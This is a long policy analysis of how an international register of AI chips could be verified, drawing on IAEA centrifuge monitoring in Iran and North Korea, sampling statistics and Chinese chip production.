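The IAEA withdrew its inspectors that month. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told its board that by November 2025 they had returned to many of the sites the strikes had missed (IAEA, 2025). Verification stopped again after new American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026). In June the IAEA could not report on the status of Iran's centrifuges.

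By late November, Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites, although it had signed a memorandum with the United States in June that gave negotiators 60 days to reach a nuclear deal. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power reactor. Iran said talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening to attack it again, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

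The IAEA has even lost track of an enrichment plant. Iran declared a new one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

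Schiff argues that rebuilding the count would first require Iran to declare what it has made and moved since February 2021. Inspectors would then count and tag every rotor and bellows they could find, along with the machines that make them. They would also interview staff and review Iran's purchases of components and raw materials. Those purchases could help set an upper limit on how many rotors Iran could have made, so supply-chain evidence becomes important again once a count has failed.

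Even with Iran's full cooperation, a count of its centrifuges would probably be incomplete. The strikes probably destroyed some of the records, Israel has killed scientists who knew the programme, and Iran probably split the knowledge among small groups to prevent leaks. The government itself may not know how many centrifuges it has. In remarks quoted by Crisis Group, Grossi warned before the wars that any new baseline would take considerable time to establish, and that the uncertainty would grow the longer the gap lasted.

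The count in Iran broke down because the government withdrew its permission, not because the counting methods failed. A government could do the same to a chip register. Everyone at least knew in February 2021 that inspectors had lost access, but knowing this did not help anyone repair the count.

A gap in the count might be easier to repair for chips than for centrifuge rotors. Iran makes its own rotors, so when inspectors lost access to the workshops, no one outside the country had a second set of production records. Most countries import their AI chips. If one of them expelled its inspectors, the manufacturers would still know roughly how many chips they had shipped there, though that figure would leave out smuggled chips. A country that made its own chips would be in much the same position as Iran.

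A gap in a chip register would also grow faster. If a country's stock grew as fast as the world's, which increased 2.6-fold in a year, about 85 per cent of its chips would be new to inspectors after two years without monitoring.

### Proposals for a chip register

One early proposal used the list of chips mainly to check what they were computing. Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that software built into each chip should regularly save a snapshot of the model it was training. Inspectors would then examine the logs of a sample of chips, according to the summary in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The inspectors would need to know which chips exist, because a sample drawn only from chips the owner chose to show them would prove very little.

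*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a central register of AI chips. Data-centre operators would tell a regulator which chips they own and where those chips are, and update the register when a chip changes hands. Inspectors would visit the declared sites and check that a random sample of the chips was there. If owners could move chips between visits, the sites would also need cameras and controls on what goes in and out. The report rates the register itself as highly feasible within a year if governments want it. It also suggests moving AI chips into a few buildings, so that inspectors would have fewer places to visit. Companies could still own the chips and use them remotely.

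Ansari describes a more demanding register, which would give each chip a unique identity and follow it from the factory until its destruction. Ansari compares this to how inspectors account for nuclear material and rates it "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. The rating is slightly more cautious than the one in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, probably because a complete history of every chip is harder to build than a list of what owners say they have. Belfield's registry would also follow chips from the factory onwards, and would begin with reports from six large companies.

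The proposals differ most in who supplies the register's entries. Owners can report chips that are already in use, but a dishonest owner can leave some out. Relying on factories' reports instead avoids that problem but misses everything sold before the register began. Governments would do best to collect both and compare them. If a manufacturer reports selling 10,000 chips to a company that declares only 9,000, inspectors can ask about the other 1,000. The IAEA checked Iraq's account of its purchases in essentially this way in the 1990s.

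### How many chips inspectors have to check

Nobody can inspect 22 million chips one by one, but a fairly small random sample can reveal that some are missing. Suppose that a share *f* of the chips on the register are not where they should be. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is in its place is 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all in place is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. If inspectors want a probability *p* of finding at least one missing chip, they need

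*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*)

checks, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Share of listed chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.13% | about 2,300 | about 3,500 |
| 0.06% | about 5,000 | about 7,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |

The third row shows the 29,000-chip run as a share of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and the fourth shows it as a share of the stock projected for the end of 2026. The total number of chips doesn't appear in the formula, so inspectors need 299 checks to detect a 1 per cent loss whether the register lists one million chips or a hundred million. For small losses, the number of checks needed is roughly 3 divided by the missing share.

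Sampling one country at a time helps if the missing chips all come from the same place. The 29,000 chips would be about 1 per cent of China's stock in mid-2026, so about 300 checks there would probably find one. But inspectors who didn't know where to look would have to make about as many checks in every large country.

Inspectors may have to visit many sites even though they need to check few chips. If the register listed 1,000 data centres of equal size, a random sample of 2,300 chips would require visits to about 900 of them. Inspectors could travel less by checking many chips at a few sites, but that works badly if the missing chips are all from one place. If one of the 1,000 sites was empty, inspectors would have to visit 950 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Timed replies would avoid most of this travel, because a server can query a chip in any connected data centre.

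A sample drawn from the register also can't include a chip that nobody registered. Auditors face a similar problem in a company's warehouse, so besides looking for the listed goods, they pick goods off the shelves and check that they are on the list. Inspectors could do the same with racks of chips, which would expose unregistered hardware at a declared site. To find a secret site, they would have to rely on the manufacturers' records or on intelligence.

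### How ordinary errors can hide a diversion

The formula assumes that a missing chip means a diverted one, but a real register would contain many innocent mistakes. If 0.5 per cent of 22 million records were wrong, that would be 110,000 chips, or nearly four times as many as the hidden run needs. (This treats each H100-equivalent as one chip, so the real number of chips is lower.)

An error of 0.5 per cent would have been much less serious in Iran. Half a per cent of 20,000 centrifuges is 100 machines, which at 5 SWU a year each would need ten years to enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb. A chip register has to be far more accurate than a centrifuge register to give the same assurance, because the stock of chips is so large compared with the number whose loss would matter.

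Innocent errors also weaken sampling. If 0.5 per cent of chips are missing for harmless reasons and another 0.13 per cent because of a diversion, 2,300 checks would on average find 11 or 12 harmless cases and 3 diverted chips. Inspectors could not detect the diversion from that total, since chance alone would often produce 14 or 15 harmless cases. To distinguish a 0.63 per cent loss from a 0.5 per cent one, with a 5 per cent chance of error either way, they would need about 36,000 checks. They would also have to know that the harmless rate was 0.5 per cent, because no sample would be large enough if it could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7 per cent.

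Inspectors would therefore have to find out what happened to each missing chip instead of relying on the total. If an investigator could resolve five cases a day, 110,000 cases would take about 90 investigators a year. That number is within reason, since the IAEA had 122 designated inspectors for Iran alone in 2025. However, some cases would have no clear answer, and a violator could try to make its own cases look like those.

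**Failures and scrapping.** Chips wear out, and owners replace old ones that use too much electricity for the work they do. Failure rates vary, but suppose for illustration that 2 per cent of the stock, or 440,000 chips, leaves service each year. If one in fifteen of those chips was falsely reported as scrapped, that would supply the 29,000 chips for the run. A dead chip can't sign a message to prove its identity, so inspectors would have to examine it physically or watch its destruction. Another approach, suggested by Iran's monitored store of spare centrifuges, is to let an owner receive a replacement only after handing in the failed chip, so that its total stock never grows through breakages.

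**Returns and repairs.** A faulty chip may go back to the server maker or the chip company, which repairs, resells or replaces it. Each step changes the owner, site or identity on the chip's record. If one company removes a chip from its list in March and the next adds it in May, the register shows no owner for two months. This is usually a harmless delay, but inspectors would see the same gap if somebody had diverted the chip. They could shorten the gap by requiring both companies to confirm a transfer before the register changes.

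The first declaration of existing chips would probably be the largest source of error. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that millions of AI chips already exist and that nobody appears to have tracked them centrally. The sellers know who bought them first, but many have since changed hands. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, enough for more than twenty hidden training runs, and their holders have good reasons not to declare them. An agreement might have to offer an amnesty for past smuggling. That would be unpopular in Washington, but any chips missing from the first declaration would make the count less reliable for as long as they work.

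If a register covered every chip made from the end of 2026 and the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the older chips would fall to about 38 per cent of the total after one year and 15 per cent after two. But they would still amount to roughly 50 million H100-equivalents, minus any that had worn out, and their shrinking share would not make a hidden training run harder if enough of them remained. Growth in the total stock would reduce the risk only if the most dangerous models came to need newer chips, or far more chips than the old stock could supply.

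In a first declaration, the largest owners' chips would probably be the easiest to count. A few dozen very large data centres hold a substantial share of the world's AI computing power, and their owners already keep careful records because the equipment is expensive. Most errors would probably come from smaller owners, resellers and warehouses, as Nvidia found when it tried to locate Megaspeed's chips. Inspectors could learn a lot by starting with the large sites, but their count would be incomplete, and a violator would presumably keep its chips somewhere they had not inspected.

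### From possession to use

A perfect register would show where every chip is, but not what it is computing. That would be enough to enforce a rule that large clusters must be registered, but an owner could still break a limit on training runs using chips that are all present and correctly listed. Similarly, a declared nuclear plant could enrich uranium beyond the agreed level. Inspectors can detect that by measuring the uranium, but they could not detect a finished training run by examining the chips, because it leaves them unchanged.

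Several other checks could help, though most are less mature than a register. Software can guess from power use and network traffic whether chips are training a model. Ansari reports that such classifiers have reached 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against an owner who is trying to mislead them. Counters inside a chip could record how many operations it has done, but Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them fully and another 4 years before enough chips have them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests rerunning part of a declared job, in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. It also suggests limiting the connections between groups of chips so that they can run finished models but can't efficiently train a large one together. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification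 for International AI Governance*, judge that nobody could verify rules about data-centre computing today, but that it would be possible after about five years of serious effort, including installing special verification hardware in data centres.

These checks would work best as a second count, of chip-hours instead of chips. An owner would list the jobs its chips had done, inspectors would verify as many as they could, and the unexplained hours would have to be too few for a forbidden run. The 29,000-chip run takes about 70 million chip-hours over 100 days. A data centre with the computing power of 700,000 H100s has nearly 1.7 billion chip-hours in that time, so its owner would have to account for about 96 per cent of them. Idle time, failed jobs and secret government work could easily use up the other 4 per cent. If the owner had several data centres of that size, the unexplained hours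 at all of them would be added together, so it would have to account for an even larger share.

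## When the watched state makes the items itself

Supplier reports, customs data and export licences are much less useful against a state that makes its own centrifuges or chips. Outsiders then have to watch its purchases of tools and materials, or persuade it to let inspectors into its factories. Experts disagree about how easily a state can become self-sufficient in centrifuges. China has already made some progress towards self-sufficiency in chips.

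### The dispute over basic centrifuges

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argues that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help and without materials that export controls can stop. The argument appears in Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) and in a chapter of Henry Sokolski's collection *Moving Beyond Pretense* from the same year. Kemp means the simple Soviet type of the 1950s, which is weaker and easier to make than the design Pakistan took from Urenco.

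Of 20 countries that acquired centrifuges, 17 started with small, simple machines, and 14 of those 17 developed them to a level suitable for weapons without foreign assistance. The independent programmes took about two years on average to get a machine ready for mass production. Kemp thinks foreign help held some countries back. Khan's customers received incomplete drawings of a difficult machine, and they became easier to detect because intelligence agencies were watching Khan.

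Albright and colleagues replied in 2013 to an earlier version of this argument. They found that every developing country in their survey had bought goods abroad for its centrifuges, and they expected new programmes to do the same, partly because foreign goods save time and are more reliable. They also thought few states would choose very weak machines. A programme with weak machines needs more bearings and other goods, and must keep far more centrifuges running. The survey describes Iraqi workshops with windows open to blowing sand, and Iranian technicians whose bare hands left corrosive residues on parts.

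The two sides are partly counting different things. Kemp's two years end when a machine is ready for mass production. Albright and colleagues count the time to a working plant, which they put at about ten years for a state that starts from nothing. A country that had no foreign assistance may also still have bought items abroad. Britain's programme, which Kemp cites as an example of independent development, later ordered its bearings from a German company.

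Kemp also disagrees with Albright and colleagues about facts. An interview with Kemp in MIT News' *3 Questions* mentions Sweden as a country that developed the technology independently, but Albright and colleagues write that Sweden worked on centrifuges from 1969 to 1979 and cancelled the programme without a functioning prototype. Kemp assumes that 5,000 basic machines are enough for a bomb a year. Albright and colleagues put the early Soviet machine's output at about half of what this implies, so a bomb a year would take about 10,000 of those machines.

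Many of Kemp's examples were industrial countries such as Japan and the Netherlands, so they are weaker evidence about a poor state. Kemp answers that the British and American teams of 1960 never had more than 15 technical staff, and that their tools were no better than those in a college workshop today.

Kemp is probably right about what a well-organised state could do, and Albright and colleagues are probably right about what most proliferating states have done. In the MIT News interview, Kemp said that the remaining barrier is knowing how to run a research programme, a barrier that seems to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. If so, tracking purchases catches the states that need outside help and tends to miss those most likely to succeed alone. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States did not learn about it for some 34 years.

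### Iran and North Korea

Iran's history mostly supports Albright and colleagues' argument. Iran started work on centrifuges in 1985 and, by their account, made slow progress until it accepted more help from the Khan network in the 1990s. Kemp thinks it would almost certainly have succeeded anyway, though nobody can test this. Iran then learned to make its own rotors, but it was still enquiring about magnets in 2011 and has since tried to buy maraging steel.

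A mature programme therefore keeps buying some items, and its purchases can reveal what it is short of. They reveal much less about how many machines it has, as the loss of monitoring in Iran's workshops showed.

North Korea is a harder case. Its enrichment programme began with about two dozen centrifuges from Pakistan, according to *Annex* (2020), a history of the programme by former IAEA deputy director general Olli Heinonen. Known purchases from around 2002 and 2003 could have supplied 8,000 to 12,000 machines, and later ones, up to 2008, several thousand more. These purchases were good evidence that a programme existed. 38 North's *North Korea's Nuclear Enrichment* (2011) explains that North Korea had bought vacuum equipment in the 1980s for a fuel factory, so when it tried to buy more in 2002, after the factory was finished, enrichment was the likely reason.

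In 2013 Joshua Pollack, a nonproliferation researcher, and Kemp presented evidence that the purchases might be ending. Using scientific journals, news reports and North Korean propaganda, they concluded that the country was learning, or had already learned, to make vacuum pumps, magnetic bearings, maraging steel and other goods for centrifuges. Pollack said that if North Korea wasn't importing these things, "we can't catch them in the act", according to the Press Herald.

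Albright and Heinonen accepted many of the technical findings but doubted that North Korea was self-sufficient. According to The Diplomat's *Experts Disagree on Recent North Korean Nuke Advances* (2013), they argued that some machine tools Pollack and Kemp took to be North Korean were European. They also pointed out that nobody knew how much North Korea had stockpiled before sanctions tightened. In *North Korean Flow-Forming Lathes*, Pollack cautioned that the photographs showed that the country had the kind of machine that shapes rotors, but not that it had used these particular machines to make them.

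*A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* (Lewis and Lair, 2025) puts North Korea's total at about 12,500 centrifuges in five halls. The known purchases up to 2008 could account for roughly that many, so that total alone doesn't prove that North Korea makes its own parts. But in September 2026 the IAEA reported a new building at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site, with room for up to 28 cascades (The Korea Times, *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, 2026). At Lewis and Lair's figure of 164 machines per cascade, it could hold about 4,600 more. A total of about 17,000, plus replacements for the machines that have crashed over two decades, would be hard to explain by the known purchases alone. North Korea has probably either learned to make most of the parts or bought a great deal that nobody noticed.

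It is also unclear what the rotors are made of. North Korea tried to buy a large amount of maraging steel in 1997, but Heinonen found no evidence that it ever obtained any. In 2010 its engineers nevertheless told visiting American scientists that their rotors were made of it. North Korea may have produced the steel itself, bought it undetected, or used a weaker material and misled its visitors, so analysts can't conclude much from failing to find a purchase. 38 North's *A Closer Look at North Korea's Enrichment Capabilities and What It Means* (2024) warns that if the rotors were aluminium, the usual estimates of the plants' capacity would be four times too high.

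Outsiders learned about North Korea's recent expansion mainly from satellite images and the government's own photographs. The country has had no IAEA inspectors since 2009. The agency reported in November that the exterior of a further extension at Yongbyon had been complete since late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). Purchases gave a useful early warning around 2002, but by the 2020s they contributed little to the count.

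### Why advanced chips are harder to make

Kemp's argument works because a centrifuge programme has a fixed technical goal. A centrifuge design from the 1950s still enriches uranium, and workshop tools have improved greatly since then. A small team can also build one machine, test it and then copy it.

An advanced chip has no such easy starting point. An H100 contains 80 billion transistors, and a factory has to build them up on the wafer in many layers, each aligned with the one below. A defect in the wrong place can ruin the whole chip. If defects fall at random with an average of *D* per unit of area, the share of chips of area *A* that have none, called the yield, is

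*Y* = e^(−*DA*).

The yield therefore falls very quickly as chips get larger. Epoch AI uses the example of a Huawei phone processor with an area of 137 square millimetres. If 70 per cent of these worked, a factory with the same density of defects would get 12 per cent of working chips at 800 square millimetres, about the size of a large AI chip. At 665 square millimetres, the size of each of the two dies in Huawei's 2025 AI chip, the same formula gives 18 per cent. Huawei's 2026 chip uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres, which raises the figure to 35 per cent. The 70 per cent is an assumption, but the calculation shows why Huawei probably moved to smaller dies.

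The finest patterns also need extreme-ultraviolet scanners, which China cannot import. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older deep-ultraviolet scanners and prints the same layer in several passes. This takes longer, costs more and creates more chances for error. SMIC's best mass-produced process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use. HBM is separately difficult to make, because manufacturers have to stack and connect many thin dies without damaging any.

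China has far more money and engineers than any of the states that have built centrifuges in secret, yet it remains years behind in advanced chipmaking. No country has a complete advanced chip industry. Even TSMC depends on scanners from the Dutch company ASML, which depends on suppliers in several other countries. A small group of engineers could not do for AI chips what Australia's team of six did for centrifuges.

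### What China makes now

China's output of AI chips is growing quickly but is still small beside Nvidia's. Huawei is the largest Chinese producer.

| | China | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei AI chips, 2024 | about 507,000 | |
| Huawei AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 to 805,000 | Nvidia: 4.5 million |
| Huawei AI chips, 2026 | about 1.5 million, or 880,000 H100-equivalents | Nvidia: 5.9 million, or 23 million H100-equivalents |
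| Cambricon AI chips, 2026 | target of 500,000 | |
| SMIC's advanced wafers per month | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 | |
| Time from wafer to finished AI chip | about 8 months | TSMC: about 3 months |

Most of the Huawei and Nvidia figures for 2025 and 2026 come from Epoch AI. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* gives the 2024 figure, which is an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis' own *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is the source for SMIC's capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* covers Cambricon, a smaller chip designer that competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers.

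No reliable public figure exists for SMIC's yields. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC on a comparable process. It also cites JP Morgan's estimate that production takes eight months.

Many of these chips are only partly Chinese. Huawei built up a stock of dies from TSMC, which CSIS put at more than 2 million and SemiAnalysis at over 2.9 million. Chinese firms also stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 chips shows how much the memory still matters:

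- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that China can make;
- 510,000 use HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled;
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.

About a third of Huawei's chips this year therefore depend on foreign memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, which would leave HBM as the main limit on production. SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about logic dies, estimating that SMIC could make tens of millions a year for Huawei if it used all its advanced capacity for them. However, the dies are of little use without enough memory.

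Chinese producers have gained most of the legal domestic market because American chips have largely disappeared from it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that the company's share in China has "now dropped to zero". His figure covers only sales. Chinese companies still have older Nvidia chips and get access to newer ones through smuggling and foreign data centres.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce around a million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Under a very optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production, it would produce 12 to 18 million in 2030. China is unlikely to make scanners that could replace the most advanced foreign ones before 2030, so SMIC will probably not get beyond roughly the 5-nanometre class this decade.

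For verification, though, China doesn't have to catch up with Nvidia. Huawei produces 880,000 H100-equivalents a year, so it would need about 12 days to make the 29,000 required for a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because Huawei's less mature software wastes more of the chips' capacity. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent its own engineers to help. But a government that wanted one forbidden model badly enough could accept a slow and wasteful run.

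A fixed FLOP limit makes chips more like centrifuges in this respect. If Chinese factories improve, a violator can eventually exceed the limit with chips that are not considered advanced.

### Chipmaking tools as items to watch

Extreme-ultraviolet scanners are almost ideal to track. ASML sells only a few dozen a year, so a single missing scanner would be about 2 per cent of annual sales, a far larger share than any plausible diversion of chips would be of chip sales. Each is about the size of a bus, weighs well over 100 tonnes and travels in many crates.

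The machine tools that shape centrifuge rotors are much less convenient.

| | Machine tools for rotors | Extreme-ultraviolet scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Several, in different countries | ASML |
| Size | Fits in an ordinary workshop | Needs a purpose-built hall |
| Servicing | A good workshop can do most of it | The maker's engineers and spare parts |
| Other uses | Rocket casings and other precise tubes | Every kind of advanced chip |
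| What one tool can do | Make rotors for a whole programme | Print some layers in a factory with hundreds of other tools |

Servicing is especially useful to an inspector. A machine-tool company may never see its product again after the sale, but ASML's engineers return regularly to maintain its scanners, so the company should know where the machines are and roughly how heavily their owners use them. Governments that ban servicing to slow a rival's factories would also lose this information. They may think the delay matters more, but the loss would be a real disadvantage if they later want an agreement.

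A scanner's location shows where a factory is and sets an upper limit on what the factory can make, but not which chips it produces. Tool sales are therefore evidence about capacity, much as the purchase of a rotor workshop was in Libya.

The main weakness is that SMIC makes China's AI chips with deep-ultraviolet scanners, not extreme-ultraviolet ones. ASML and the Japanese company Nikon have sold deep-ultraviolet scanners in much larger numbers, many of them to China and many for making ordinary chips. Both companies could still list their sales, but inspectors would have to track hundreds of machines, including some that owners have resold.

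Other tools may give earlier warning of what a chipmaker is planning. Huawei wants to stack logic dies to make up for its less advanced transistors, and plans to do so in AI chips from 2030. To bond the dies, its partners need machines that export controls mostly don't cover. Besi, the Dutch company that leads the market for one type, made about 27 per cent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent by the fourth quarter. In early 2026 its orders for these machines more than doubled from a year earlier.

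Epoch AI rightly calls this signal noisy. Chinese companies use similar machines to make ordinary storage chips, and Besi does not publish which customers placed the orders. EV Group, which makes another important type of machine, is private and publishes no sales figures. An inspectorate with the right to ask both firms for their customer lists could learn much more than the public can.

The history of rotor tools suggests that none of this will last indefinitely. In the 1960s, Britain turned to state arms factories for the most sensitive parts of its centrifuges. Those factories had Britain's only flow-forming machine, which shapes rotor tubes. By 2009, North Korea had flow-forming machines too. Scanners are far more complicated and should spread much more slowly. But Huawei has already set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, and once China can build adequate scanners, ASML's records will no longer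 cover all of the country's factories.

### Monitoring the factories

If a state makes its own chips, inspectors have to get from its factories the records that foreign suppliers would otherwise hold. They could count chips as they leave the factory and enter them in the register before anyone can hide them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions monitoring fabrication plants as one way to make a first count of chips. It favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow.

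Iran's rotor workshops were under a similar arrangement after 2015. A chip factory would need at least four checks.

**Declared capacity.** The owner would list its factories, their scanners and the number of wafers they can process each month. Inspectors could compare the list with toolmakers' sales records. Electricity use would provide a rough check from outside. Ansari notes that researchers have proposed using it to verify that a factory has shut down. It would be less helpful for a factory that is supposed to keep running, since AI chips and phone chips take about the same amount of power to make.

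Inspectors would count the wafers entering the factory and find out what it prints on them. They could often tell an AI chip from a phone chip by its size, without studying the circuits.

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of an H100, so the 29,000-H100 run would need about 58,000 of them, or 116,000 dies. A standard 300-millimetre wafer fits about 140 dies, of which about 50 would work at a yield of 35 per cent. The whole run would therefore take about 2,300 wafers, which is little more than a day's production at SMIC's estimated advanced capacity for 2026.

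**Yields.** A correct wafer count is not enough if the factory can misstate how many dies work. If it uses 20,000 wafers a month for AI chips and reports a yield of 33 per cent when the true figure is 35, it would have 56,000 unreported dies a month, enough for the hidden run in about two months. Yields also change as engineers improve a process, so a difference of two percentage points would not look strange. Inspectors would have to see the test results or count the good dies themselves, and also watch the factory destroy the bad ones.

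**Memory.** HBM currently offers a better chance of detection, because China has so little of it. Each Ascend 950 with Chinese HBM needs four stacks, so 58,000 chips would take about 230,000 stacks. That is nearly a quarter of the Chinese-made HBM that Huawei will use in 2026, compared with a few per cent of one month's wafers. An inspector at the memory factories could hardly overlook it. But this advantage is temporary. If China's HBM production grew 18-fold by 2030, as in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, the share would fall to little more than 1 per cent. A violator could also use chips with the slower memory, which appears to be closer to the kind in phones and is much harder to track.

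These checks depend on inspectors knowing about every relevant factory. An advanced chip factory is much harder to conceal than a centrifuge hall because it needs a large building, cleanrooms, a lot of power and deliveries from many specialised suppliers. A more realistic danger is a known factory that makes AI chips while its owner declares only phone chips. Huawei is building its own factories, and SemiAnalysis notes that American export controls do not cover all of them. These factories could eventually match or exceed SMIC's capacity, so inspectors would need access to them too.

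Commercial secrecy would be a serious obstacle everywhere. A chipmaker's yields reveal its costs, and its wafer schedule reveals which customers are planning new products. TSMC makes chips for competing companies, none of which would want a foreign inspector to see its orders. Inspectors could limit the damage by reporting only the number of AI chips, if both governments trusted them to keep the rest secret.

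China would have another reason to refuse. A full inspection would show the United States which tools and materials Chinese factories lack, and American officials could use that knowledge to tighten export controls. The inspection might also expose smuggled memory and TSMC dies obtained through front companies. China probably wouldn't open its factories unless the United States agreed not to use the findings to tighten export controls. An amnesty for past smuggling, which a first declaration of chips might need anyway, could also cover the factories.

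The United States would have to accept the same checks on its own suppliers. Most of the chips it uses come from Taiwan, so inspectors acceptable to Beijing would have to work in TSMC's factories. That may be the hardest part, because China claims Taiwan as its territory.

### Whether the opportunity is closing

Ansari argues that governments have limited time to set up monitoring of this kind. Chipmaking is becoming less concentrated in a few companies, while the verification hardware that a treaty would need most, such as counters inside chips, is the least mature. If work on those counters had begun when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, they would be in wide use between late 2031 and early 2034, according to an estimate the paper cites. By then, China might already have its own scanners.

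The history of centrifuges gives some support to this worry. In 1960 the United States saw that centrifuges could help more countries make bombs and persuaded its allies to keep the technology secret. But it had already released the basic information, and according to Kemp nine countries had successful programmes within a decade. Albright and colleagues would add that later programmes still bought goods abroad for many years, so control did not end when the knowledge spread.

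However, the argument combines two kinds of concentration, and one could end without the other. Foreign companies now control some things that China cannot replace, chiefly scanners and the best memory. Their governments can use this control to demand information or impose conditions, but that leverage will shrink as Chinese products improve. Advanced chipmaking within China is also concentrated in a few companies. SMIC and Huawei make or will make most of the logic chips, while the memory company CXMT and a much smaller firm, XMC, supply the HBM. This second concentration will probably last, so inspectors would still have only a few sites to visit in 2035.

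The deadline is therefore most pressing for plans that don't rely on China's consent, such as Belfield's coalition of suppliers. The coalition's leverage depends on China's need for the best chips, which Epoch AI's forecasts suggest will last at least until 2030. The spread of chipmaking would be much less of a problem for an agreement that China had willingly joined. Inspectors, cameras and wafer counts don't require new hardware in the chips, so governments could start using them as soon as they agreed to.

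The strongest reason to start inspections early is that inspectors cannot watch past production. By Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's estimates, Huawei will have made about 2.8 million AI chips from 2024 to the end of 2026. Inspectors who arrived in 2027 would have to use Huawei's own records to reconstruct where those chips went. Inspectors who arrived in 2031 would have more to trace. Under the optimistic forecast for Chinese memory, the chips made in 2030 alone would have 14 to 20 times the total computing power of those made in 2026.

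## What tracking purchases has caught, what it missed and how late

Purchases have given early warning of several secret centrifuge programmes but have seldom been enough to expose one. The table compares the five best-known cases. The first purchases are the earliest known to outsiders, and the year of exposure is when outsiders could publicly show that an enrichment programme existed.

| State | First known purchases | First known warning from them | Exposure | What exposed the programme | How far it had got |
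|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1975–76 | 1978 | 1979 | Purchases, and press reports about them | Small-scale enrichment, with the main plant under construction |
| Iraq | About 1987 | Late 1980s | 1991 | Defeat in war, inspections and defectors | Prototype centrifuges |
| Iran | 1987 | Early 1990s | 2002 | An exile group, then inspections | A pilot plant under construction |
| Libya | 1997 | 2000 | 2003 | Informants in the Khan network and Libya's own disclosure | Small test cascades, no enriched uranium |
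| North Korea | Late 1990s | 2002 | 2010 | Its own invitation to American scientists | A plant said to hold 2,000 machines |

The Iraqi row covers only centrifuges. Iraq had begun a wider secret effort to enrich uranium in 1981, according to Albright.

In all five cases, a company or government had reason to be suspicious within about five years of the first known purchase. Proof took another one to about ten years.

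Pakistan is the only case in which purchases gave the decisive clue. Khan told an Egyptian newspaper in 1999 that the programme had bought most of its goods through foreign front companies, including some in Japan and Singapore, which added commissions of 15 to 25 per cent. In 1978 an order for inverters, which supply the current for centrifuge motors, led to questions in the British Parliament. Britain tightened its controls later that year, after the first inverters had left, and in 1979 the United States cut off most of its aid to Pakistan. The warning came early enough to be useful, since Pakistan was still several years from having a bomb, but it did not stop the programme. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

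Purchases also raised suspicions about Iraq. In March 1990 British customs officers seized electrical parts for nuclear triggers at Heathrow airport, ending a sting operation that began when the Californian manufacturer reported an odd enquiry. But Iraq's largest enrichment effort used giant electromagnets, a 1940s method that few experts expected anyone to revive, and nobody outside Iraq understood this until a defector and inspectors uncovered it in 1991. Albright and colleagues found that centrifuge goods dominate the known cases of illicit nuclear trade, which makes it tempting to watch mainly for those and overlook other methods.

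Western governments were following suspicious Iranian orders by the early 1990s, but an exile group publicly named the Natanz site in August 2002. Early the next year, inspectors at the pilot plant found casings for more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuges. Western intelligence agencies found Iran's second plant, at Fordow, and their governments announced it in September 2009, before it had started operating.

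Libya is a mixed case. Informants told American intelligence about the shipments, the seizure of the *BBC China* provided proof, and Libya then disclosed the rest. In October 2002, the United States had enough evidence from purchases to accuse North Korea's government of secret enrichment. But no outsider saw a centrifuge plant there until November 2010, and by then the country had tested two plutonium bombs.

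Inspectors have sometimes found what tracking purchases did not. Baker notes that the IAEA's first inspections in North Korea showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. However, the agency's older inspection system missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria, as well as South Korean purchases for a weapons programme.

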